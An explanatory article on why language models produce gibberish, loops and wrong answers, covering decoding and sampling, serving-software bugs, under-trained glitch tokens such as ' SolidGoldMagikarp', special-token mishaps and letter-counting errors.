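# Gibberish, Loops and Glitches: Unpredictable Failures of Language Models

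## How a language model produces text, and where it can go wrong

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. It calculates a probability for each piece that could come next, adds one of those pieces to the end of the text, and repeats the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok are language models combined with software that takes in questions and sends back answers. They do many difficult tasks well, but they occasionally fail on ordinary requests, sometimes in ways that even a tired or careless person would not.

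*Grok Is Having a Hard Time* (McKay, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a user asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, for a PDF and got back text that began "match it without and your they and two for planets". A month later, ChatGPT's voice mode spelled "seventeen" correctly but insisted, through every objection, that the word has three e's (Landymore, 2026, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*). Grok's reply was incoherent, while ChatGPT's was fluent English with one wrong number. Following a prompt all the way through helps show how the same sort of program can produce both.

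### From prompt to answer

Take the question "How many Ds are in DEEPSEEK?", which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put to several chatbots.

The software first places the question in a *chat template*, the exact layout used in the model's training conversations. *Special tokens*, which are separate from ordinary text, mark where the user's turn starts and ends and where the model's answer starts. A reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, also has tokens that mark where the thinking starts and stops.

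Next the *tokeniser* cuts the text into *tokens*, the units that the model reads and writes. A token is often a word or part of a word, and every token comes from a fixed list, the *vocabulary*. A realistic split of the question is:

How / many / Ds / are / in / D / EEP / SEE / K / ?

Kalai and colleagues show one way to split DEEPSEEK into tokens, but another model's tokeniser may split it differently. The tokeniser then replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. In a small example from the tutorial *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy*, the words "not all heroes wear" become 1, 0, 2, 4. From this point on, the model works with numbers, not letters.

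The *embedding* is a table that holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the vector for every token in the prompt and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, the vector at each position takes in information from earlier positions and goes through further arithmetic. The *weights*, numbers set during training, determine what that arithmetic does.

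After the last layer, a second table, the *unembedding*, converts the final vector into a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. If h is the vector and W is the unembedding matrix, the logits are Wh. Researchers can apply the same matrix to the vector from an earlier layer, a method known as the logit lens. *Logit Lens & Tuned Lens*, from Oliver's Notes, explains that early layers often yield common or locally plausible tokens, while late layers usually settle on the token the model finally emits. It also warns against treating this sequence of predictions as a record of deliberation.

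The *softmax* function converts the logits into probabilities. With z_i for the logit of token i and T for the *temperature*, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it. Suppose, with invented scores, that the vocabulary had only four tokens:

| Next token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
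|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 86.7% | 66.4% | 49.4% |
| 3 | 2 | 11.7% | 24.4% | 30.0% |
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.2% |
| cheese | −3 | 0.0005% | 0.16% | 2.5% |

Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increases the probability of the absurd continuation from about 1 in 190,000 to 1 in 41. Real vocabularies contain many thousands of absurd continuations, and their small probabilities add up.

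Two rules keep that tail out. *Top-k* keeps only the k most probable tokens, and *top-p* keeps only the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With T = 1 and a top-p of 0.9, only "2" and "3" remain in the example, with probabilities of 73% and 27% after rescaling to add up to one. This removes "cheese", but also the right answer.

The software then picks a token. It can always take the most probable one (*greedy decoding*, or temperature 0) or draw at random according to the probabilities (*sampling*). In *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy*, five draws after "not all heroes wear" give capes, hats, capes, capes and pants. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the text and feeds the whole sequence back into the model for the next step. It repeats this until the model produces the special token that marks the end of an answer, or until it reaches a length limit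 and cuts the text off. The tokeniser turns the token numbers back into text for the user.

### What one bad token does to the rest

This procedure never erases a token. Once "cheese" is in the text, every later step treats it as part of what came before, just like the user's own words.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how a model's earlier mistakes affect its later work in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. A model that got each step right with a constant probability p would get t steps right in a row with probability p^t, which falls to one half after about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, or 69 steps for p = 0.99. The models did worse than a constant rate would imply. Qwen3-32B, the best in the group, was almost perfect on the first turn, but fewer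 than half of its runs were still free of errors after 15 turns.

Longer text alone could have caused the decline, so Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history with a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy on turn 100. The model made more errors when the history contained more of them. Models with over 200 billion parameters, which coped well with a long and correct history, still got worse when the history contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation will continue a history full of errors with more errors. Reasoning models from the Qwen3 family did not show the effect even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training rewards success at the task, and their thinking did not refer to the earlier answers.

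The difficulty of each step also seems to matter. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models from the same family wrote out a counter and raised it by one at each step, and the counter stayed correct where the running total had failed.

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested text closer to gibberish than wrong totals are. They took correct chains of thought from nine open-weight reasoning models, inserted random characters into one step until it was unreadable, and let the model continue. In another version, they replaced the step with an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia. The models still nearly always reached the right answer in at least five of eight attempts. Damage did more harm early in the chain than late, and recovering from this kind of noise could make the reasoning more than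 three times as long.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, got a less comforting result. They inserted reasoning about a different question into the models' own thinking. The models tended to continue it, even though they could usually tell that such a passage was irrelevant when asked directly. With short passages, the larger models did worse than the smaller ones. Von Recum and colleagues damaged one step in a chain that was sound up to that point, on problems that all the models could solve, whereas Yang and colleagues opened the chain with unrelated text. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement. Both groups used open-weight models far smaller than the leading hosted ones, so the exact rates may not apply to those.

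### Sorting failures by where they start

In *microgpt*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trains and runs a small model in 200 lines of Python and remarks that "everything else is just efficiency". For a commercial chatbot, that efficiency requires a very large amount of software. The *serving stack*, the hardware and software that run a trained model, has to handle many conversations at once, divide the model among several chips, and keep intermediate results in memory to avoid recalculating them for every new token.

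In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 929 bugs in five widely used inference engines, the programs that run language models. More than 35% of the bugs had symptoms other than a crash. Some bugs produced garbled characters, meaningless text, output of abnormal length or repeated strings.

The serving stack is only one place where a failure can begin:

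| Stage | What happens there | A failure that can begin there |
|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser | Text becomes tokens, and tokens become text | A wrong letter count; odd behaviour on a token that was rare in training |
| Chat template | Special tokens mark whose turn it is | An answer that runs on past its proper end |
| Learned weights | Tokens become logits | Insistence on an emoji that does not exist; a phrase that repeats without end |
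| Choice of the next token | Logits become one token | Word salad; a stray character from another script |
| Serving software | All of the above runs at speed on real chips | Gibberish, or answers that are slightly worse than they should be |
| Training rewards | Developers score answers and adjust the weights towards high scores | A pet word or habit that turns up where it does not belong |

A single failure can involve more than one stage. A model miscounts letters partly because of the tokeniser and partly because its weights fail to compensate, and training rewards affect the output only through the weights. Readers also can't confidently tell from the output which stage failed, since word salad can come from too high a temperature or from a faulty calculation on a chip. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 resolved cases in which two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang,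 returned degraded output without reporting an error. The causes were spread almost evenly: 30.6% lay in the general machinery of the serving program, 25.5% in how it implemented or configured a particular model (including chat templates), 24.5% in the small programs that do the calculations on the chip, and 19.4% in rounding.

### Sorting failures by what they look like

A user sees only the output, where failures fall into three kinds. *Incoherent text* conveys no meaning. A *loop* repeats the same words or steps without making progress. A *wrong answer to a narrow question* is an error on a short question whose answer anyone can check, such as how many e's a word has.

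A program can find incoherent text and loops by counting. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) labels an answer incoherent if more than 35% of its words are filler and fewer than 15% are distinct, or if digits make up over 30% of it. It labels an answer a loop if the same three-word sequence recurs at least five times. These thresholds would need adjusting for other tests, since a table of figures would fail the digit rule. Factual errors have no such surface signs, so the paper used a second language model to judge them. Loops are common enough that *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a survey of failures reported by users of open-source models, gives them their own category, with 46 cases.

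People usually use *hallucination* to mean a somewhat different failure, such as an invented citation with a believable title and year for a publication that does not exist. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. When they asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different titles, all wrong. Facts like dissertation titles and birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, so a model learns them only if its training text repeats them often enough. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on errors from this. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

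Word salad falls outside that definition because nobody could believe it. Kalai and colleagues do classify the miscounted letter as a hallucination, but they attribute it to a model poorly suited to the task, not to a missing fact. The word is in the prompt, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reliably got the count right by spelling the word out. Kalai and colleagues propose to stop grading models in a way that scores a guess higher than "I don't know". This might well reduce invented dissertations, but it would not help with loops.

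### Random or systematic, visible or silent

A failure is *random* if it goes away on a retry and *systematic* if it comes back every time, even if the exact wording changes. In the example with the invented scores, a top-p of 0.9 gives "2" on some attempts and "3" on others, but never the correct "1". When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 about DEEPSEEK in ten independent trials, it also returned "2" or "3" each time.

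Repeated errors are good evidence of a systematic fault only if the trials are independent. ChatGPT's repeated "three" within a single conversation is weak evidence, since each earlier "three" was part of the input for the next. A fresh conversation is a better test, but it can also mislead, because a fault can apparently persist for one user and be absent for another. Grok's account advised users to start a new chat or regenerate the answer, yet some still got gibberish after refreshing the page, according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026), while journalists at TechCrunch could not reproduce the problem.

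The other distinction is between *visible* failures, which anyone who looks at the output will notice, and *silent* ones, in which the output is wrong but looks normal and triggers no error. Gu and colleagues use "silent" more broadly, for any degraded output that the software returns without an error message, including gibberish. The narrower sense is more useful for judging whether a reader would catch the mistake.

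In one case, a fault in vLLM cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model on a standard test by nearly 30% without any warning. In a problem about a sandwich order, the faulty copy correctly calculated $15 for the subs, $3 for the chips and $2 for the cookies, but then added them as 15 + 15 + 15 and gave a total of $100. A sound copy of the same model got $29. The developers spent months on wrong diagnoses before they found the cause, a misuse of the mechanism that limits how far back in the text some of the model's layers can reach.

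## Tokens the model barely saw in training

A prompt can go wrong as early as the tokeniser, which developers usually build before they train the model, often on a different body of text. A string that is common in the tokeniser's text may have its own entry in the vocabulary but be almost absent from the model's training text, so the model has little or no chance to learn how people use it. Researchers call such an entry a *glitch token*, because a prompt containing one can make the model misread a word, change the subject or write gibberish.

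### How useless entries get into a vocabulary

Most tokenisers use *byte-pair encoding*. The algorithm starts from single bytes or characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbours, and merges it into a new vocabulary entry. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose. Because the merges depend only on frequency, a single repetitive document can add entries to the vocabulary. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found clear cases in StarCoder2, a family of coding models whose developers published the tokeniser's training text. Several long tokens came from one document that repeated mock Latin to show how long a variable name in Java can be. Others came from a Wordle game whose word list covered Swiss German dialects.

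Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. The algorithm builds the username " TheNitromeFan" from shorter pieces and keeps those pieces as tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary therefore contains " TheNitrome", but the tokeniser uses the longer token whenever the full name appears, so the model almost never sees the fragment.

Training changes a token's vector in the embedding only when the token occurs in the text. If it never occurs, the vector keeps its small starting values, or shrinks towards zero if the developers apply *weight decay*, a rule that makes weights slightly smaller at every step. The unembedding behaves differently, because the model scores every token at every position. Write w_i for token i's row in that table, h for the model's final vector, and p_i for the probability of the token. Let y_i be 1 if the token really comes next and 0 if it doesn't. In the simplest form of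 training, each step changes the row by

−η (p_i − y_i) h

where η is a small step size. For a token that never occurs, y_i is always 0, so every step pushes its row a little further away from h. All the unseen tokens get nearly the same pushes, and their rows end up pointing in much the same direction. The result is a very low score for each of them, even when the user has just typed the token and asked for it back.

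### " SolidGoldMagikarp"

In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described on the forum LessWrong a set of tokens that GPT-2 and GPT-3 mishandled. The embedding vectors of these tokens lay unusually close to the mean of all the embedding vectors. The most famous was " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space. The basic test was to ask a model to repeat the token. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that text-davinci-003, a later model from the GPT-3 family, answered "Distribute" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp".

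The string looks like a username, and usernames are a common source of such tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. GPT-4 turned a similar string, " davidjl", into "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". Willison, in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, suggests that it came from davidjl123, a user who had written 163,477 posts in a Reddit forum devoted to counting. That many posts could easily be enough for a name to get its own token. If the developers then left the forum out of the model's training text, the model would have learned nothing about the token.

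The exact characters in the prompt matter. Li and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 about the game studio Nitrome and got a sensible answer. When they deleted one space, the name became the single token "TheNitrome" and the model wrote about curry dishes.

A token that works in one model can also fail in another that uses the same tokeniser. GPT-J and Phi-2 reuse GPT-2's tokeniser but were trained on different text. Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in both, but it did not meet their strict criterion in GPT-2.

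### Finding the tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo wanted a method that would work on any model with public weights. It has three steps.

The first step tests the tokeniser alone, by turning each token into text and running the text back through the tokeniser. If a different token comes out, no ordinary input can produce the original, so it is set aside as unreachable. Tokens that hold only part of a character are also set aside, because no one can put them into a test prompt.

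In the second step they ranked the remaining tokens by how untrained their vectors look. In most models the embedding and unembedding are separate tables, and the indicator is simply the length of the token's embedding vector. A length near zero suggests that training rarely touched it. Other models use one table for both purposes, and there they relied on the shared direction of unseen tokens. They averaged the rows of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, to get a reference vector u, and calculated the cosine distance of every other row from it:

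d_i = 1 − (w_i · u) / (|w_i| |u|)

A distance near 0 means that the token points the same way as the unused ones.

The third step checks the model's behaviour. Land and Bartolo took the 2% of tokens with the most suspicious scores and gave the model repetitive prompts that made each of these tokens very easy to produce. They counted a token as under-trained only if its probability stayed below 1% in every prompt.

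The developers of OLMo v1.7 publish its training data, so the researchers could check the indicators against that data. The indicators correlated with how often each token occurred, for common tokens as well as rare ones. The researchers also ran the behavioural check on all 49,575 eligible tokens. Of the 191 that failed, 175 were in the 2% that the indicators ranked as most likely to be under-trained, so testing only that 2% would have missed about one failure in twelve.

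Typically 0.1–1% of a vocabulary turned out to be severely under-trained, but some models fell well outside that range:

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed / tested | Confirmed share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 / 999 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 / 999 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 / 993 | 0.02% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 / 639 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 / 2,540 | 0.43% |
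| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 / 5,117 | 0.31% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 / 2,966 | 1.62% |

These numbers support the mismatch explanation. GPT-NeoX and its tokeniser were trained on the same dataset, and only ten tokens failed. OLMo uses nearly the same tokeniser but was trained on different text, and more than 170 failed. Qwen's developers took over an OpenAI tokeniser and added about 50,000 tokens, including archaic Chinese characters and Korean ones that are well formed but never occur in normal text. Since 83% of the Qwen candidates failed, there are probably more failing tokens beyond the 2% cut-off.

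The method needs the model's weights, and for models with a shared table, somebody has to pick the reference tokens by hand. It also covers only byte-pair tokenisers. The strict threshold misses some tokens that still cause trouble in normal prompts, so the counts are best read as the number of severe cases.

### Finding them by behaviour

Li and colleagues tested all 182,517 tokens in three vocabularies on seven models, including GPT-4. They asked the model to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens and count its characters. If the model failed any of the three tasks, they classified the token as a glitch token. They found 7,895 glitch tokens.

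They sorted the wrong answers into five kinds:

- *Spelling mistakes*, where the answer is close to the input. Llama 2 13B returned the German "wurden" as "werden".
- *Incapability*, where the model declines or says that it can't do the task. Only GPT-4 did this.
- *Hallucinatory completion*, where an unrelated word comes back. GPT-3.5 repeated "davidjl" as "justice".
- *Question repetition*, where the model returns part of the request or asks what the string was.
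- *Random characters*, mostly in response to tokens made of punctuation.

When GPT-4 failed to repeat a token, it produced random characters 72% of the time. Answers to glitch tokens averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for normal ones. One string of punctuation made text-davinci-003 insult the user.

Testing a whole vocabulary takes hours, so Li and colleagues built a faster search called GlitchHunter. Glitch tokens tend to lie close together in the embedding space, so the program links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours and divides the network into clusters. It tests a 5% sample from each cluster, keeps the clusters in which enough of the sample fails, and builds a new network from the tokens in them. It repeats these steps until a round removes no more tokens, then returns those that remain. On eight open-weight models, 99.4% of the tokens it returned were real glitch tokens, and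 it found 63% of all the glitch tokens in the vocabularies. A search took about 73 minutes, compared with six hours for testing the full vocabulary.

In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) recorded how much each position drew on earlier ones (its *attention*) and how active the units in the model's layers were. These values formed compact groups for normal tokens but were scattered for glitch tokens. In Llama 2 the difference was largest in the later layers, so the harm from a poor starting vector seems to grow as the calculation proceeds.

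GlitchProber uses the model's internal values to detect glitch tokens. It tests a random tenth of the vocabulary by asking the model to repeat each token, then trains a simple classifier on those tokens' internal values. The classifier screens the rest of the vocabulary, and GlitchProber runs the repetition test on every token it flags. Across five models it found 64% of the glitch tokens in about an hour and a half, compared with 27 hours for testing every token. Zhang and colleagues also report 100% precision, but this follows from the design, since a flagged token stays on the list only if it fails the same test that defines a glitch token. More serious limits are that the method misses more than a third of the glitch tokens and can't run on a hosted model whose internals are closed. *GlitchMiner* (2024) instead looks for tokens after which the model's predictions are unusually uncertain,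 and reports better accuracy than the earlier methods.

Zhang and colleagues also ran GlitchHunter and measured a recall of only 27%, compared with the 63% that Li and colleagues had found. Most of this gap comes from what each group counted as a glitch token. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, Li and colleagues' figures imply about 2,300 glitch tokens, while Zhang and colleagues counted 6,425, a fifth of the vocabulary. GlitchHunter found more glitch tokens in Zhang and colleagues' test, but its recall was measured against a much longer list. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 in the base version of the same model.

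The prompts probably explain much of this. Li and colleagues showed the model worked examples and wrote the opening of its answer. Zhang and colleagues asked the model to repeat the token and accepted only an exact copy. Land and Bartolo made repetition as easy as possible and counted only tokens that the model still could not produce. A figure for "glitch tokens" is hard to interpret without knowing the test used, and the strictest test comes closest to capturing the mechanism described above.

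### " Nameeee" and other tokens in DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model. In early 2025 an independent investigator extracted the models' shared vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens and removed almost half of them, mainly Chinese text and pieces of characters. They then asked V3 twice, in slightly different formats, to repeat each of the remaining 70,698 tokens.

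The token " Nameeee" produced one of the strangest results. V3 often returned it as an unusual symbol, an emoji or an acronym containing an M. Given some context, V3 usually treated the token as a word, which sometimes fit and sometimes didn't. R1 occasionally treated " Nameeee" as the special token that ends its thinking. Its chain of thought then broke off and its answer became confused.

Other tokens produced output related to their meaning. The model replaced "everydaycalculation" with the names of other tools for teaching mathematics. Many of the non-English cases were words from Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. V3 associated "kasarangang", which means "moderate", with temperatures and the sign °C, possibly because Cebuano Wikipedia often uses the word to describe climate. The model had seen these tokens enough to learn the contexts they appear in, but not enough to learn the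 words themselves.

When R1 received one of the English glitch tokens alone, it often began solving a specific mathematical problem, as if the user had set one. R1 may have fallen back on the sort of question that is common in its training because the prompt contained almost no usable information. That explanation is simpler than a mix-up with another user's conversation, which someone who saw only the answer might suspect.

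The survey is exploratory. It gives no count of confirmed tokens and leaves out the Chinese half of the vocabulary, and some of its results did not recur. The test also missed tokens because the quotation marks in the prompt can merge with the start of a string and change how the tokeniser splits it.

### Special tokens are a different problem

Unlike under-trained tokens, which have too little meaning for the model, special tokens have a very definite meaning. The token that ends an answer, or the one that ends the model's thinking, appears in an enormous number of training conversations, and the model learns to act on it. This causes problems when such a token enters through ordinary text, which can happen if the tokeniser converts a typed marker into the real special token and the surrounding software doesn't filter it out.

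DeepSeek's V3, which answers without first writing a chain of thought, repeated DeepSeek's end-of-thinking token like any other string, while R1 treated it as an instruction. In one experiment, the investigator had V3 identify the token and then switched to R1 in the same conversation. R1 tried to close a chain of thought that was already closed, mistook its own attempt for a message from the user, and kept replying to itself.

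A tokeniser can produce a special token from text that contains no marker. StarCoder2's tokeniser lacks an entry for one byte, and Land and Bartolo found that it substitutes the end-of-text token whenever that byte appears. They also found that AI21's Jamba model gave the start-of-text token a probability of about one in 100 million as output. This resembles under-training, but the token had clearly occurred in training, and the low probability is correct because the token belongs only at the beginning of a text.

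Some odd replies involve neither kind of token. In July 2026 users found that a short unfinished message could make Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 write at length about something they had never mentioned. The example in Hruss's *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026) is "see the below" followed by a dash on a new line. Hruss thinks the model continues the incomplete prompt as if it were still writing the user's part. If the prompt mentions a proof or a story "below", the model produces one and, when asked, answers that the user supplied the text.

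*I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) describes sending 649 punctuation prompts to Claude Opus 5, which responded to one of them with about 5,000 tokens on a cartographer. Hyphens and dashes are among the most common tokens, so rarity in training can't be the cause. An unclear boundary between the user's turn and the model's is a more plausible explanation, though nobody outside Anthropic can check this by examining the model's weights.

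### Has the problem shrunk?

Individual glitch tokens disappear when a company replaces its tokeniser. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many strings from the old vocabulary, and that some candidate glitch tokens that broke Claude 2.1 had no effect on the Claude 3 models. But GPT-4o's new vocabulary introduced its own glitch tokens, many of them phrases from Chinese advertising.

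GPT-5, released in August 2025, still used that vocabulary. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a word for "people" in Malayalam, a language of southern India (Finke, 2025, *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data*). OpenAI had published the weights of gpt-oss, a smaller family of models with the same tokeniser, so Finke could use its embedding to pick suspicious tokens and try them on GPT-5. He tested 49 Chinese tokens, mostly phrases from gambling and adult websites, four times each. GPT-5 failed to translate 19 of them in any attempt and got 18 right every time. Anthropic's Claude 4, which has a different tokeniser, translated all 49.

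Finke's candidates had unusually long embedding vectors, although the theory predicts short ones for tokens that never appeared in training. One reader objected that a vector's length depends on many factors and isn't conclusive by itself. GPT-5's partial success suggests that many of these phrases did appear in its training data, but rarely. Finke also counted about 936 very short vectors in gpt-oss, roughly 0.5% of the vocabulary, which is similar to the share in 2024 models. Some of these may be slots that OpenAI deliberately left empty.

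The broadest recent scan is Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*. They tested every token of ten open-weight models on repetition, spelling and length, and between 12% and 20% of each vocabulary failed at least one task. Counting characters is hard for language models even with ordinary words, so the repetition failures are more informative here. The figures below use only those:

| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens not repeated exactly | Share |
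|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 32,000 | 3,058 | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 11,733 | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,256 | 10,049 | 7.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 21,740 | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 12,204 | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 248,320 | 16,884 | 6.8% |

The first three models are older, and the last three are from 2026. By this measure, the share of affected tokens has fallen slightly at most, while their number has grown with the vocabularies. These percentages are not comparable with Land and Bartolo's 0.1–1%, because Tang and colleagues required an exact copy and included tokens that hold only part of a character, which Land and Bartolo had left out. The models also had to answer without generating any reasoning first. Nobody seems to have published a comparable full scan of the leading hosted models.

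The paper also gives some of the best evidence that the failures come from the token itself and not from the string it represents. In one model, the string "fortawesome", part of the name of an icon library, is a single glitch token, and the model responded to it by describing a game about building forts. Tang and colleagues kept the text and the model the same but replaced the token's number with the numbers of several ordinary tokens that spell the same string. The model then described the icon library. With a suitable replacement for each token, 85% of the glitch tokens passed all three tests.

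Better tokenisers could prevent some of these entries. *MUTANT* (2025) filled the last tenth of a vocabulary with sequences of several words instead of ever rarer word parts. A model with about a billion parameters using this vocabulary had far fewer under-trained tokens than one with a standard tokeniser of similar size. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found groups of ethically concerning words in a small Qwen model that appear to come from too much exposure in training rather than too little. A search for under-trained tokens would miss these words.

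### How often a user would meet one

Li and colleagues found that their glitch tokens made up more than 2% of the text in three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. At that rate, a 500-token answer would contain ten glitch tokens, and chatbots would hardly be usable if each one caused a visible failure. The figure is so high because a token counted if it failed any of three tests. The list for one model includes "doesn", the first part of "doesn't", which a model can misspell while still using the full word correctly.

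Severely under-trained tokens are, by definition, very rare in text that resembles the training data. Suppose a vocabulary has 1,000 of them and each occurs 100 times in a trillion tokens of ordinary text, so that one appears about every 10 million tokens. Someone who exchanged 1,000 tokens a day with a chatbot would encounter one about every 27 years, while a service with 100 million such users would process about 10,000 a day. The figures are invented, but the example shows how a fault that is negligible for one person can be routine for a provider.

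The interface reduces the risk further. Many glitch tokens begin with a space or need a particular character before them. DeepSeek's chat page strips spaces from the start and end of a message, so a user can't send the token " Nameeee" by itself there.

Some users are more likely than others to encounter these tokens. Programmers paste in identifiers, log files and fragments of web pages, which is where strings like "useRalative" and "PostalCodesNL" come from. Speakers of Cebuano or Abkhaz may encounter such a token in an ordinary word. Tang and colleagues tested five models on a sample of 2,000 glitch tokens each. They asked questions about the string, had the model copy it exactly, and had it complete a code identifier. The models failed at least one of these tasks for 71% of the tokens. A miscopied identifier in a program or database is much harder to notice than an answer about curry.

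## Why models miscount letters and misread numbers

Glitch tokens cause trouble because they are rare in training, but models also make mistakes with common words. For a long time, even the largest models answered that "strawberry" contains two r's instead of three. The tokeniser hides the letters from the model, which is the popular explanation for the error, but experiments since 2024 suggest that this is only part of the cause.

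### What the model receives

*LLMs can't see pixels or characters*, a post on LessWrong, shows what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, receives when a user types "How many R's are in strawberry?" The tokeniser turns the question into eight numbers:

5299, 1991, 460, 885, 553, 306, 101830, 30

Here 101830 stands for "strawberry" and 460 for "R". The number 101830 doesn't show that the word has ten letters or that three of them are r's, so that information has to come from the model's weights.

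The older GPT-4 tokeniser cuts the bare word "strawberry" into three tokens, whose numbers appear in the blog post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024). To answer correctly, a model would need the last column of this table:

| Token | Number | r's it contains |
|---|---|---|
| str | 496 | 1 |
| aw | 675 | 0 |
| berry | 15717 | 2 |

It would then have to add 1 + 0 + 2. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) states the general rule. If a word consists of the tokens z_1 to z_n, the number of times the letter a occurs in it is

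#_a(word) = #_a(z_1) + #_a(z_2) + ... + #_a(z_n)

Since the vocabulary is finite, a lookup table of how many times each letter appears in each token would be enough to count letters. For 100,000 tokens and 26 letters, that is 2.6 million small numbers, which is very little for a model with billions of weights. So a model can count letters without receiving them one by one, if its weights hold the right entries and it adds them up.

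Models have difficulty learning which letters each token contains, because ordinary text seldom mentions facts such as how many r's are in "berry". They also have to learn the spelling of the same word several times, because the word can be split into different tokens. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists 16 ways "strawberry" can appear in a text, with different capitals and with a space or punctuation mark in front. GPT-4's tokeniser uses 22 different tokens across these forms. With a single quotation mark in front, for example, the word becomes 's / tr / aw / berry.

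### Models can often spell what they can't count

Even so, models learn a good deal of spelling. In *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer* (2025), a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model correctly spelled out 97.4% of 814 English words that were single tokens. Models are worse at manipulating letters than at listing them. When asked to insert an "a" after every "e" in "intelligence", GPT-4o returned "intellaigenca" instead of "intealligeancea".

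A model can also write out every letter and still get the total wrong. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) quotes a standard model that spelled S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y correctly, reported one R, and then answered two. By then the letters appeared separately in the text, so tokenisation no longer obscured them.

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested this more systematically by asking nine models how often a given letter occurred in each of 500 sampled English words. GPT-4o got 82.4% right, while the eight open-weight models got between 27% and 61%. To expose the letters, the researchers then separated them with spaces, dashes or commas, and in another test forced the tokeniser to split each word into single-letter tokens. No separator helped all the models, and single-letter tokens left accuracy about the same or lower.

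The models could read single letters. When Xu and Ma fed them film reviews letter by letter, the models still judged whether a review was positive with only a small loss of accuracy. Xu and Ma conclude that tokenisation isn't the reason for the miscounts.

The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The models had learned from ordinary tokens, and changing the input afterwards doesn't undo that training. One commenter on the LessWrong post compares it to surgery on someone born blind, who doesn't see normally straight afterwards. Other researchers also disagree with Xu and Ma. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) compared strings of repeated letters, which a tokeniser normally fuses in groups of two to four, with strings whose letters were separated by delimiters. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, place that work among the studies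 that treat tokenisation as crucial.

Rabe and colleagues ran a fairer test by changing the training. They trained pairs of models on the same data in the same order, but added information about each token's spelling to its embedding in one model of each pair. In the largest pair, with about 800 million parameters, this raised the share of correct letter counts from 12.6% to 27.4%. This is good evidence that hidden spelling causes some of the errors. But the model with the added spelling still got almost three quarters of the counts wrong, and neither model could reverse a single word. These models were very small, so the gain may be a different size in large ones.

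### Tokens merge into words inside the model

Spacing out a word's letters may help so little because the model puts them back together. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues studied how Llama 2 handles words that span several tokens. These tokens often have nothing to do with the word's meaning. "Northeastern", for example, may be split into n / ort / he / astern, none of which is "north" or "east".

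The researchers trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers, to identify the preceding tokens from the model's internal vector at the last token of such a word. Around layer 10, both those tokens and the last token itself became harder to identify, though the researchers had expected the vector to store the preceding ones. Feucht and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model has replaced the pieces with one representation of the whole word.

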